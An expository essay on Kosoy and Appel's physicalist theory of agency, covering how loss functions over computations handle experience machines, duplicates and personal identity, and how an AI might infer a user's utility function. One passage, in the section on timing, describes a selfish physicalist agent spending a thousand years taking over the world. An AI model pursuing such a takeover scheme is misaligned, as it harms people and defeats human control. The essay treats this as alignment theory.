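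Ann's theory of people describes them by their beliefs, wishes, promises and grudges. She uses it to predict that Ben will be hurt if she forgets his birthday, and that he will forgive her by the weekend. In the construction for hidden states, this theory would be T, the program that computes each state from the one before, and each state would record what everyone believes, wants and feels.

Human values have similarly persisted as science has changed. Parents kept loving their children after learning that brains work by electrical signals, or that electrons are ripples in a field. Like a loss function defined by T, Ann's attachment to Ben has never depended on the physics of his body.

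Getting T right is harder. Physicists have written their theories down, whereas Ann's theory of people is implicit and often mistaken. If T predicts that Ben will forgive her on Saturday and he forgives her on Sunday, the world has not run T on that history, so the reconciliation does not lower her loss. She can avoid this by treating the day as one of nature's moves. But if she leaves too much open, a computer game whose characters bear grudges and forgive one another will also run T. T has to be loose enough to include real people and strict enough to exclude the game's characters. Kosoy and Appel give no rule for deciding how much to leave open.

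Some people also value things unrelated to people, such as a remote valley staying wild after the last human dies. A theory of plants and animals could play the same role for the valley as T does for Ben, so this is not a serious objection.

One reader said he couldn't get from his messy intuitions about computation to the formalism. Kosoy has other reasons for the theory. She expects there to be a simple mathematical theory of agency, as there is of probability, and thinks it must explain how agents can have goals that are not about their senses. Her theory is the best candidate she has found, judging by its simplicity, its natural properties and the theorems she can prove with it. These reasons don't show that people's values are about computations, so the theory is worth checking against people's actual preferences.

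### Real friends and simulated ones

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as though we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

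A selfish physicalist agent would plug into the machine, because its loss depends only on its own experiences. If Ann's loss function depends on T, she would refuse. The machine shows her a healthy Ben, but it computes only what it needs to make him look healthy to her. Nothing runs the program that determines how Ben himself would think and feel on a healthy day, so her loss is as high as if he were still ill. She refuses the machine for the same reason she refuses to bribe the clinic.

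Suppose instead that the machine simulates Ben and everyone else Ann knows in full, so that they have minds, and that all of them are well. If she writes a novel, she has to think it up herself, and other people read it. A physicalist Ann could plug in without losing anything she values. She would have most of what Nozick said we want, but not the contact with a deeper reality.

She can also express part of that wish. Her loss function could use a larger program that simulates the whole Earth, including its computers, and give no credit for a Ben who exists only as software on one of them. But if some other computer ran this larger program, she would have to accept the people in it as real. However large a program she chooses, she can care about anything that happens inside it, but not about whether the whole program is being run as a simulation.

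It is unclear how much people care whether their experiences are real. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. About half of those who had no reason to expect a bad life outside chose to stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they do not want to give up the life they already have.

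The 2025 repair does not change this, but it lets Ann count a simulated Ben's existence as a harm. Before the repair, she could only decline to count it as a benefit.

### Does it matter how often something happens?

Nick Bostrom's "Quantity of Experience" (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication. A physicalist agent's values are closer to Unification, because α does not record how many times the world runs a program.

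One of Bostrom's arguments concerns a universe so large that every possible experience happens somewhere. If repeated experiences add nothing, then sparing someone pain achieves nothing, because the same pain exists elsewhere anyway. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* describes how such repetition could arise by chance if particles kept moving forever after the universe had run down. Large numbers of particles would occasionally converge on the same spot, and given enough time, they would form a near-duplicate of our galaxy, matching it molecule for molecule.

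In a universe like that, the world runs all of Ann's programs whatever she does. Kosoy and Appel answer that if everything happens anyway under some hypothesis, the agent's choice hardly affects its loss under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis hardly influences what the agent does.

Suppose Ann gives weight 0.99 to the endless universe and 0.01 to a small one, in which the doctor would raise Ben's chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.6. The endless universe contributes the same amount to her loss whether or not she pays. In the small one, paying reduces her expected loss by 0.3, which lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The loss from anything she gives up to pay is also multiplied by 0.01, so she chooses as she would if she were certain that the universe was small. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can also more or less ignore worlds in which it does not exist.

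Kosoy and Appel note that this can fail for contrived loss functions, such as one that depends on the agent's actions but not on its observations. A less contrived problem is that Ann would have no reason to help Ben if she became certain that the universe was endless, whereas people who believe in an endless universe still take their sick friends to hospital.

A physicalist agent can count copies if they are inside a single program. If T simulates a whole hospital, a state with two patients in pain is different from a state with one, even if the patients are exactly alike, and the loss can be twice as high. A designer who thinks that two servers running the same torture are twice as bad as one could include the servers in T. Kosoy's objection to counting was that nobody can say exactly when two computers become one. The designer would have to settle that by choosing a definition.

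But if the entire hospital exists twice, with the same staff and patients, the agent has to count it once. No choice of T can express a preference for a universe with endless repetitions of good lives over a universe with one run of them.

The original theory also implied that an extra copy of a person could never make things worse. This followed from monotonicity, which the repair removes.

### Does it matter when it happens?

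The sets α cover the whole history of the universe and contain no dates. Kosoy points out that, as a result, giving very little weight to the distant future would not keep a selfish physicalist agent from pursuing harmful long-term schemes. For such an agent, caring about the near future means caring about runs of its program on short histories, and a run has the same value whether it happens early or late in physical time. The agent could spend a thousand years taking over the world and then run itself on the short histories it likes best.

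Ann's wish for Ben to recover this winter is easier to accommodate, because T can include a calendar. T's states can record the season, Ben's age and whether Ann is still alive, and her loss can be low only if he recovers while she is there to visit him. She cannot care about delays that T does not record. If everything stopped for a million years between two heartbeats and then carried on, the history would be the same. Most people probably would not mind such a pause.

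Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a harder case. You wake up in hospital and cannot remember the day before. Either you had ten hours of very painful surgery yesterday, or you are going to have one hour of it later today. Most people hope they had the ten hours, because then the pain is over. A physicalist agent that wants less pain in its life has to hope for the one hour still to come.

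But any agent that assigns a fixed utility to each complete history would hope for the single hour, whatever its theory of physics, so this conflict has nothing to do with computations. Representing the patient would require a utility function that changes over time, and Kosoy already proposes to model people as having changing preferences.

### Ben and his double

Suppose someone scans Ben while he sleeps and builds an exact duplicate. One of the two men will wake up in Ben's bed and the other in a locked laboratory. Ann wants the man she has known for thirty years to wake up at home.

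If T describes people only by their minds, she cannot have this preference. Both men have the same memories and would react in the same way to anything they saw. The world therefore runs the same two computations, Ben waking up at home and Ben waking up in the laboratory, whichever body is in the bed. She can care more about one man than the other because their experiences differ once they are awake, but she has no reason to prefer either arrangement of the bodies.

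A physicalist might reply that neither Ann nor the two men could ever find out which man was the original. This is a weak defence, because the theory's main attraction is that it lets Ann care about things she never finds out. The same reasoning would also have made the forged letter as good as a real recovery.

Ann can have her preference if she chooses a different T. The program can describe bodies as well as minds and keep track of where each body has been. A night that ends with the original body in the bed is then a different history from one that ends with the duplicate there, so she can assign them different losses. The theory leaves it to whoever writes T to decide what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers who disagree about personal identity would write different programs.

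Ann still cannot prefer our Ben to the Ben in a distant galaxy that matches ours exactly. If our galaxy disappeared and the other one continued, her loss would not change. A physicalist would answer that the distant galaxy contains an Ann too. A physicalist agent locates itself by looking for where its program is running, so "here" refers to both galaxies equally. This answer is consistent, but it probably would not comfort many people.

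Copying also raises a question about one's own future. Suppose someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, there will be ten exact copies of Ann, each looking at the same red wall. If it lands tails, there will be one Ann, looking at a green wall. Based on the coin alone, she should expect to see red with a probability of 1/2. If she counts all the Anns equally, the probability is 10/11. A physicalist agent doesn't need an answer, because its loss depends on which computations run, and each of the two here has a probability of 1/2 of running. Many people would still feel that there is a fact about which wall they will see.

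### Why do people think some outcomes are worse than nothing?

The remaining conflicts would arise with either bridge transform. Before the repair, the theory also had to deal with the common belief that some outcomes are worse than nothing, which a monotone agent cannot act on. A reader asked Kosoy how the theory could model humans at all, given how easily they imagine such outcomes. She replied that she did not know, but offered a list of possible explanations, ranging from "boring" to "weird", that was longer than the list of four she and Appel had given in the 2021 paper.

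Kosoy and Appel suggest that an apparent preference for nonexistence could really be a prior that is biased towards not believing in death. An agent has never died before, so if its prior is open-minded, it has to give some weight to the possibility that something comes after death. Suppose a monotone agent assigns a loss of 1 to nonexistence, 0.9 to a life of agony and 0 to a happy afterlife. If it gives the afterlife a probability of 0.2, death has an expected loss of 0.8, which is lower than the 0.9 for agony. Kosoy and Appel suggest that something similar may hold for agents that are not selfish.

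The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation does not cover the case that most needs explaining: many people are sure that nothing follows death and still think that some lives are worse than no life. The agent in the example would prefer the agony if the probability of an afterlife were below 0.1.

Kosoy's longer list includes an argument she also made to Matolcsi, that in a finite universe agony takes up room that happiness could fill. But an empty universe wastes even more room, so this argument cannot explain why someone would choose one over a universe full of agony.

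One of the stranger suggestions on the list is that people who thought for long enough would become convinced that a god or a simulator had made their world, and that this would be the right conclusion for them. Another is that people are confused in thinking that hell is worse than death. If only the best-off future copy of a person matters, and there is always a dead copy, then someone whose fate became worse than death would stop experiencing it. This is hard to reconcile with the many people who have lived through torture and remember it.

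Kosoy and Appel's remaining option was to accept the odd conclusions. One commenter on the paper supported this by speculating that natural selection made people desperate to avoid certain kinds of intense suffering because our ancestors sometimes faced situations that could reduce their chances of leaving descendants to almost zero. The preference for not existing would then be a side effect of a mechanism that usually keeps people alive, and the commenter suspected that this preference would not survive unlimited reflection. But natural selection also gave people their capacity for friendship, and learning this does not make them value their friends less.

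Kosoy has conjectured that all sufficiently advanced minds converge on a single type, and her best guess is that this type is the physicalist agent. If she is right, people might accept the odd conclusions after changing a great deal, but that wouldn't show that the conclusions describe what people value now.

Since the repair, the theory lets an agent rank nonexistence above agony without any of these explanations. The repair corresponds to another possibility on Kosoy and Appel's list, that something was wrong with the formalism.

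### People who are not physicalists

Kosoy and Appel considered it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors' environment did not require them to be, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically privileged. This explanation is still useful after the repair because it also applies to the conflicts unrelated to monotonicity. Someone who wonders which wall she will see, or who wants her own galaxy to survive rather than its duplicate, is treating her own point of view as special.

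Kosoy and Appel thought this might call for a theory of "cartesian agents in a physicalist universe". Such an agent would need to add a *theory of epiphenomena* to its physical hypothesis, to predict things the physical description leaves out, such as which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. In the coin example, the theory would have to give 1/2, 10/11 or some other answer.

Kosoy later outlined a way for an AI to serve a person who thinks like this. She calls the AI a *transcartesian agent*. It does not treat itself as privileged, but it does treat its user that way. To each physicalist hypothesis it adds a map

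τ: Φ → (A₀ × O₀)*,

which assigns to every physical state a history of the user's actions and observations. Here A₀ is the set of actions the user can take, O₀ is the set of observations she can make, and the star stands for sequences of any length. The actions in the history must be the ones that the user's own program outputs.

The loss can then be a function of the user's history. Because it does not depend on α, it does not have to be monotone, so the user can regard a long life of agony as worse than a short, pleasant one. The map τ also determines which history is hers, so if there are several copies of her, the loss can depend on a particular one.

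The drawback is that τ is a bridge rule, so a transcartesian agent may come to believe it is living in a simulation when a physicalist agent would not. Kosoy accepts this, arguing that a user who really is a cartesian agent would find the same hypothesis convincing, so the user and the AI would still agree. That is true, but they could both be wrong, and the AI might then act on that false belief.

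A loss that depends only on the user's history also brings back the problem of the forged letter, since the history includes what Ann reads but not how Ben is. Kosoy therefore allows a hybrid loss that depends on both the user's history and the pair (*y*, α), and requires it to be monotone in how much the world computes. Ann could use the history for her own experiences and the pair for Ben's health. The conservative bridge transform would presumably make the monotonicity requirement unnecessary.

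The hybrid is closer to how people think than a purely selfish or purely physicalist loss. Most people worry about their own future from a first-person view and about a stranger's from a third-person view. But τ singles out only one person. Ann also wants our Ben to survive, not just the Ben in the distant galaxy. To express that, she would need a map for Ben too, and one for each other person she loves in the same way.

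## Could a person's utility function be worked out with this theory?

Suppose some physicalist loss function describes everything Ann cares about. She couldn't write it down, and asking her would give only a rough idea of it, so anyone who wanted to help her would have to infer it from her behaviour. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 paper includes a measure of how well a program pursues a given goal. In 2022 Kosoy proposed using this measure in reverse, to find the goal that a person's behaviour serves best.

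### A measure of intelligence

Let G be an agent's program and G* the policy it actually follows. The measure also needs a loss function L, a prior ζ, and a baseline ξ, which is a probability distribution over policies. Draw a policy π at random from the baseline, and find the probability that it does at least as well as the agent's own. The agent's intelligence, *g*, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

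g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log₂ Pr_{π∼ξ}[L_pol(π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(G*, ζ)].

L_pol, the theory's usual score for a policy, is the worst-case expected loss under each hypothesis, averaged using the prior. If the logarithms are base 2, *g* is in bits.

Suppose the baseline consists of 1,024 equally likely policies, one of which is the agent's. If no other policy does as well, the probability is 1/1,024 and *g* is 10 bits. If 512 policies, including the agent's, do at least as well, the probability is one half and *g* is 1 bit. If they all do, *g* is 0. Each extra bit means that half as many policies do at least as well as the agent's.

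An agent has a separate *g* for each goal. A chess program may have a very high *g* for winning at chess, but its *g* for Ben's health is 0, because how it plays doesn't affect his health, so all its policies tie for that goal.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline, which gives a policy that takes *n* bits to describe a weight of about 2^(−*n*). An agent's own policy always does as well as the agent, so if that policy takes *n* bits to describe, the agent's *g* can't be much more than *n*. This means no agent can have an infinite *g*, though they expect that there are agents with arbitrarily high *g*.

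### From the measure to a utility function

Kosoy called her proposal PreDCA, short for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance". She later reworked it as Physicalist Superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes as a hypothesized method for an AI to learn its user's values reliably and act on them.

The AI first has to find its user. Under each of its hypotheses, the bridge transform determines which programs the world runs. The AI looks among these for its *precursors*, the programs that could have prevented it from existing by following a different policy. If Ann switched the AI on, she is a precursor, but so are the engineers who built it. To tell them apart, Kosoy suggests measuring how closely each precursor's observations are linked to the AI's actions, and how soon the link appears. Ann reads everything on the AI's screen as soon as it appears, while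 the engineers may hear about it months later or never.

Kosoy points out a gap in this test. If a hypothesis implies that Ann will certainly switch the AI on, then assuming that she leaves it off contradicts the hypothesis, and the AI learns nothing from the test. Kosoy suggests that the AI could also use vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave Ann's choice open.

Once the AI has identified Ann's program, it gives each possible utility function U a weight proportional to

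2^(g(G | U) − K(U)),

where g(G | U) is the intelligence of her program if U is its goal, and K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A utility function gets a high weight if it is simple and Ann's policy is unusually good at maximizing it. With 1,024 equally likely policies and some made-up description lengths, the calculation might go like this:

| Possible goal | K(U) | Policies at least as good as Ann's | *g* | *g* − K(U) |
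|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is well | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben is ill | 6 | 1,021 | about 0 | about −6 |
| Nothing matters | 1 | 1,024 | 0 | −1 |
| Ann does exactly what she does | 12 | 1 | 10 | −2 |

The weights are 8, 1/64, 1/2 and 1/4, so "Ben is well" gets about 91 percent of the total. The last goal fits Ann's behaviour perfectly, as a similar goal would fit anyone's, but it has to describe her whole policy. Picking out one policy from 1,024 takes 10 bits, which cancels the highest *g* she could have.

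A reader of the proposal noticed that this cancellation depends on the baseline. Suppose Ann makes a billion yes-or-no choices in her life, and the baseline gives every possible sequence of choices the same weight. Her *g* for the goal of making exactly the choices she makes is then a billion bits. If a program for her brain takes only 600 million bits, that goal has a score of about 400 million, and the AI may conclude that it is her only goal.

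A simplicity baseline prevents this, because her *g* then can't be much more than 600 million. But it causes a different problem if it ignores how long programs take to run. For any utility function U, there is a short program that searches through every policy for the one that maximizes U. Its length is K(U) plus some constant *c*, and it does at least as well as Ann, so her *g* can't be more than about K(U) + *c*. So no goal can score more than about *c*, however well she pursues it. A limit on running time would exclude these searches. Kosoy treats computing resources as part of the definition of intelligence, but the choice of limit could affect which goal scores highest.

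### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong showed how little one can conclude about a person's values without assumptions of this kind. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* divides a person into a reward function R and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer who knows the person's policy π wants to find the pair (*p*, R) for which *p*(R) = π.

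Suppose Ann can pay for a doctor, which gives Ben a 0.8 chance of recovery, or bribe the clinic, which leaves it at 0.5. She pays for the doctor. On the rational reading, she wants Ben to be well, so the options are worth 0.8 and 0.5 to her, and she takes the higher. On the anti-rational reading, she wants him to be ill, so the options are worth −0.8 and −0.5, and she takes the lower because she always chooses what she values least. Both readings predict the same choice here and in every other case she could face, so observing more of her choices can't show which is correct.

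Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because we can turn one reading into the other with only a few bits, by reversing the sign of the reward and replacing "highest" with "lowest". Mindermann and Armstrong prove that any pair of a planner and a reward function has a reversed version of nearly the same complexity, as long as the description language can express such operations briefly.

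They also prove that some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. For example, Ann might value nothing and have a planner that produces her actual policy whatever the reward. Or she might be perfectly rational and get a reward of 1 for each thing she in fact does. Describing either pair takes little more than describing her policy, and no pair can have a much shorter description than the policy, because every pair determines it. The explanation most people would find sensible is probably longer, since it has to specify all her biases. They give good arguments for this last claim, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has a precise definition of "sensible".

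A helper who guesses someone's reward function wrong can do serious harm. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that if the helper knows nothing about that function, then whatever the helper does, some reward function would make the loss at least half the largest possible.

### What the score and the source code change

Kosoy's rule separates the two readings of Ann's goal. If her goal is for Ben to be ill, nearly every policy does better than hers, so her *g* is about 0. In the table, "Ben is well" scores about 9 bits more than "Ben is ill", which makes it about 512 times as likely.

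This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem. Kosoy's rule has no planner that looks for the worst option, because it assumes from the start that people are good at getting what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call such a premise a *normative assumption* and conclude that any successful method needs one. They point out that people must already share such assumptions, since we constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The assumption that Ann isn't trying to fail is one of the safest.

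It helps much less with ordinary mistakes. Suppose Ann is superstitious and never signs anything on the 13th of the month, which sometimes delays Ben's treatment by a day. If 64 of the 1,024 policies do at least as well for Ben as hers, her *g* for "Ben is well" is only 4, and the score is 4 − 5 = −1. A rival goal is "Ben is well, and Ann signs nothing on the 13th". If her policy is the best one for that goal, *g* is 10. If the extra clause takes 4 bits, the rival's score is 10 − 9 = 1, and it is four times as likely as the original goal. If the clause takes 8 bits, the rival's score is 10 − 13 = −3, and the original goal is four times as likely.

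The AI thus decides whether the superstition is one of Ann's values by comparing the length of a clause with the number of policies that clause rules out. The numbers might be the same for a neighbour who signs nothing on Saturdays for religious reasons, but most people would want the AI to respect the neighbour's rule and help Ann overcome her superstition.

Utility functions can also differ in situations that a person's policy never leads to. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change a utility function far from the best policy and leave that policy optimal. The answer was that one could, and that a conjecture in the article was therefore false as stated. For example, Ann would never forge a letter, so her utility function could be changed to make everything that happens after a forgery worth 0, the lowest value, and her policy would be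 as good as before. But an AI with this function would be indifferent to everything that happened after she forged a letter. The change makes the function more complex, which counts against it. It may also raise her *g*, because some policies that used to match hers involve forgery and now do worse.

Under the 2018 theorem, an observer can't separate values from errors even with perfect knowledge of the policy in every state. Knowing Ann's source code would be a great advantage over watching her for a few years, because the code determines what she would do in situations she never encounters. But the theorem already assumes the observer knows this.

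The code could also help because the policy of an agent in Kosoy's theory includes the programs it chooses to run on its computer, as well as its outward actions. She compares these programs to the agent's conscious thoughts. Two people who both pay for the doctor could therefore get different scores if one has carefully worked out Ben's chances and the other pays out of habit. To apply this to Ann, someone would have to decide which part of her brain is the agent and which part is the computer it uses. Even then, this might not distinguish the superstition from the religious duty, since people can think very carefully when following either.

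### Ascribing preferences to a physical object

A similar method had already appeared in ethics. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, wants to define the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, in a world where nobody has marked which objects have preferences. His world is a cellular automaton or something like it, and a *structure* is a pattern of cells at a particular time. He applies Bayes's theorem to the question of what a structure wants:

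P(u | str) = P(str | u) · P(u) / P(str).

P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximize *u* would choose this structure. It is low if many other structures would serve *u* equally well. For example, we don't say that a stone wants to increase the entropy of the universe, because entropy would increase around almost anything else in its place too.

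This has the same effect as *g*. Suppose there are 1,024 possible structures and the being chooses at random among the best. If only one structure is best for *u*, the being chooses it with probability 1. If 512 are tied for best, it chooses each with probability 1/512. Kosoy's rule gives a *g* of 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the weights also differ by a factor of 2^9 = 512.

Oesterheld treats the result differently from Kosoy. He defines a structure's welfare as the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of looking for the one correct function. If Ann's superstition has a 0.2 chance of being one of her values, it gets a fifth of the weight. In his view, there is only the structure, with no hidden true utility for the average to estimate, and the probabilities are ultimately subjective. Kosoy's scores similarly depend on the choice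 of baseline and prior, so they aren't measurements of something in Ann's head.

He acknowledges that averaging utility functions also has a problem, because doubling a utility function doubles its weight in the average without changing the preferences it expresses. Kosoy's *g* avoids this because it depends only on how a utility function ranks policies. The problem returns if the AI has to combine several utility functions into one, as it does when its hypotheses differ on who its user is and what she wants.

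He also lets identical structures at different times have different utility functions, so that one of them can care about its own happiness without caring about its duplicate's. A physicalist agent, however, doesn't treat two runs of the same program on the same input as separate things to care about.

### Where people differ from the ideal agent

The theory describes an agent as a definite program with access to its own code. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this assumption and note that some earlier decision theories made it too. A computer program can meet it by quining, a standard trick for reproducing its own text, but nobody can do this with a brain. The AI could still measure Ann's *g*, because the AI, not Ann, needs her code. It is harder to decide what her program is. It may or may not include her hormones or the diary she relies on, and a stroke could replace it with a different one.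 One reader summarized the proposal as having the AI consider all the programs that could have produced the user's behaviour and choose the one that looks most like an agent. This gives a definite answer but is biased towards making Ann seem more purposeful than she is.

Human memory is also unreliable. Kosoy and Appel's fair rule, which makes an agent answerable only for histories it has actually experienced, deals with memories that someone else has planted. It wasn't designed for cases where Ann is sure she posted a letter that is still in her coat pocket. An AI could handle such a case by giving Ann's program her true history as input and treating the false memory as a processing fault, which would lower her *g* a little. Ann can't do this when making her own decisions, because she doesn't know which of her memories are false.

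People's values also change. Under Kosoy's proposal, the AI can't make its task easier by changing what Ann wants, because it considers only the program she was running before the AI was switched on. The proposal doesn't settle what to do if she wanted different things at twenty and at sixty, or if she would have changed her mind next year without any interference.

A single utility function may not correctly describe a person's values even at one moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values can't be compared. Suppose Ann can't decide between moving abroad to look after Ben and staying near her daughter. If the two options had equal utility, a slightly cheaper flight would settle the matter, but it doesn't, and she isn't being irrational. A set of utility functions could represent her state of mind, since some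 could assign more utility to moving and others more to staying, by margins too large for the cheaper flight to change. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the loss function as a subject for future work, and a set of utility functions would fit naturally into their theory, which already uses sets of probabilities.

The same article objects that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The article proposes that AI systems follow standards appropriate to their social role instead of anyone's preferences. If that is right, even a perfect method for finding Ann's utility function would not be enough to decide how an AI should treat her.

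The theory's worst-case rule can also distort the inference, because people don't assume the worst about everything they are unsure of. An AI that assumes they do will misread their preferences. People do sometimes follow the rule, as in an example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a chance of exactly one third, than on black, which could have a chance of zero.

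In the umbrella example, if carrying the umbrella is a loss of 0.5 for Ann and she goes by the middle of the range for rain, 0.4, she leaves it at home. An AI that assumes she prepares for the worst case, 0.6, will conclude that carrying it is a loss of at least 0.6 for her, mistaking her optimism about the weather for a dislike of umbrellas. One reader made the general point that the same good policy can require strange-looking utility functions if we assume the agent following it is a pessimist.

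Kosoy and Appel don't solve this, but the theory allows for a solution. A hypothesis can contain definite probabilities for the weather, as long as it leaves the outputs of programs open. The AI would then need to know which of Ann's beliefs are definite. This is part of the puzzle about sharing a person's prior, because her *g* depends on the prior ζ. If the AI knows that the doctor is a fraud and judges Ann by its own beliefs, it may conclude that she wants to make a fraud rich.

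Finally, people often act badly by their own standards. Kosoy answers that her method doesn't require them to be perfect, since it works with any *g*. She suspects that a person's utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous when *g* is limited. She suggests that the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously, and says that the method needs much more research. Caution would help with Ann's superstition, because an AI that gave some weight to both readings could get the papers signed on the 12th, which is good for Ben on either reading.

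This works only when some option is acceptable on every reading, and the number of readings may be very large. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things. Everyone agrees this is a bias. To correct for it, an AI would need to know how strong it is in each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

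People can't simply tell the AI which of their choices are mistakes, because their opinions about that are unstable too. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagreed about which choice was rational when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked them about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If Ann's opinion of her own superstition depends on whom she last spoke to, the AI needs a rule for choosing among her opinions, and neither her source code nor her *g* provides one.
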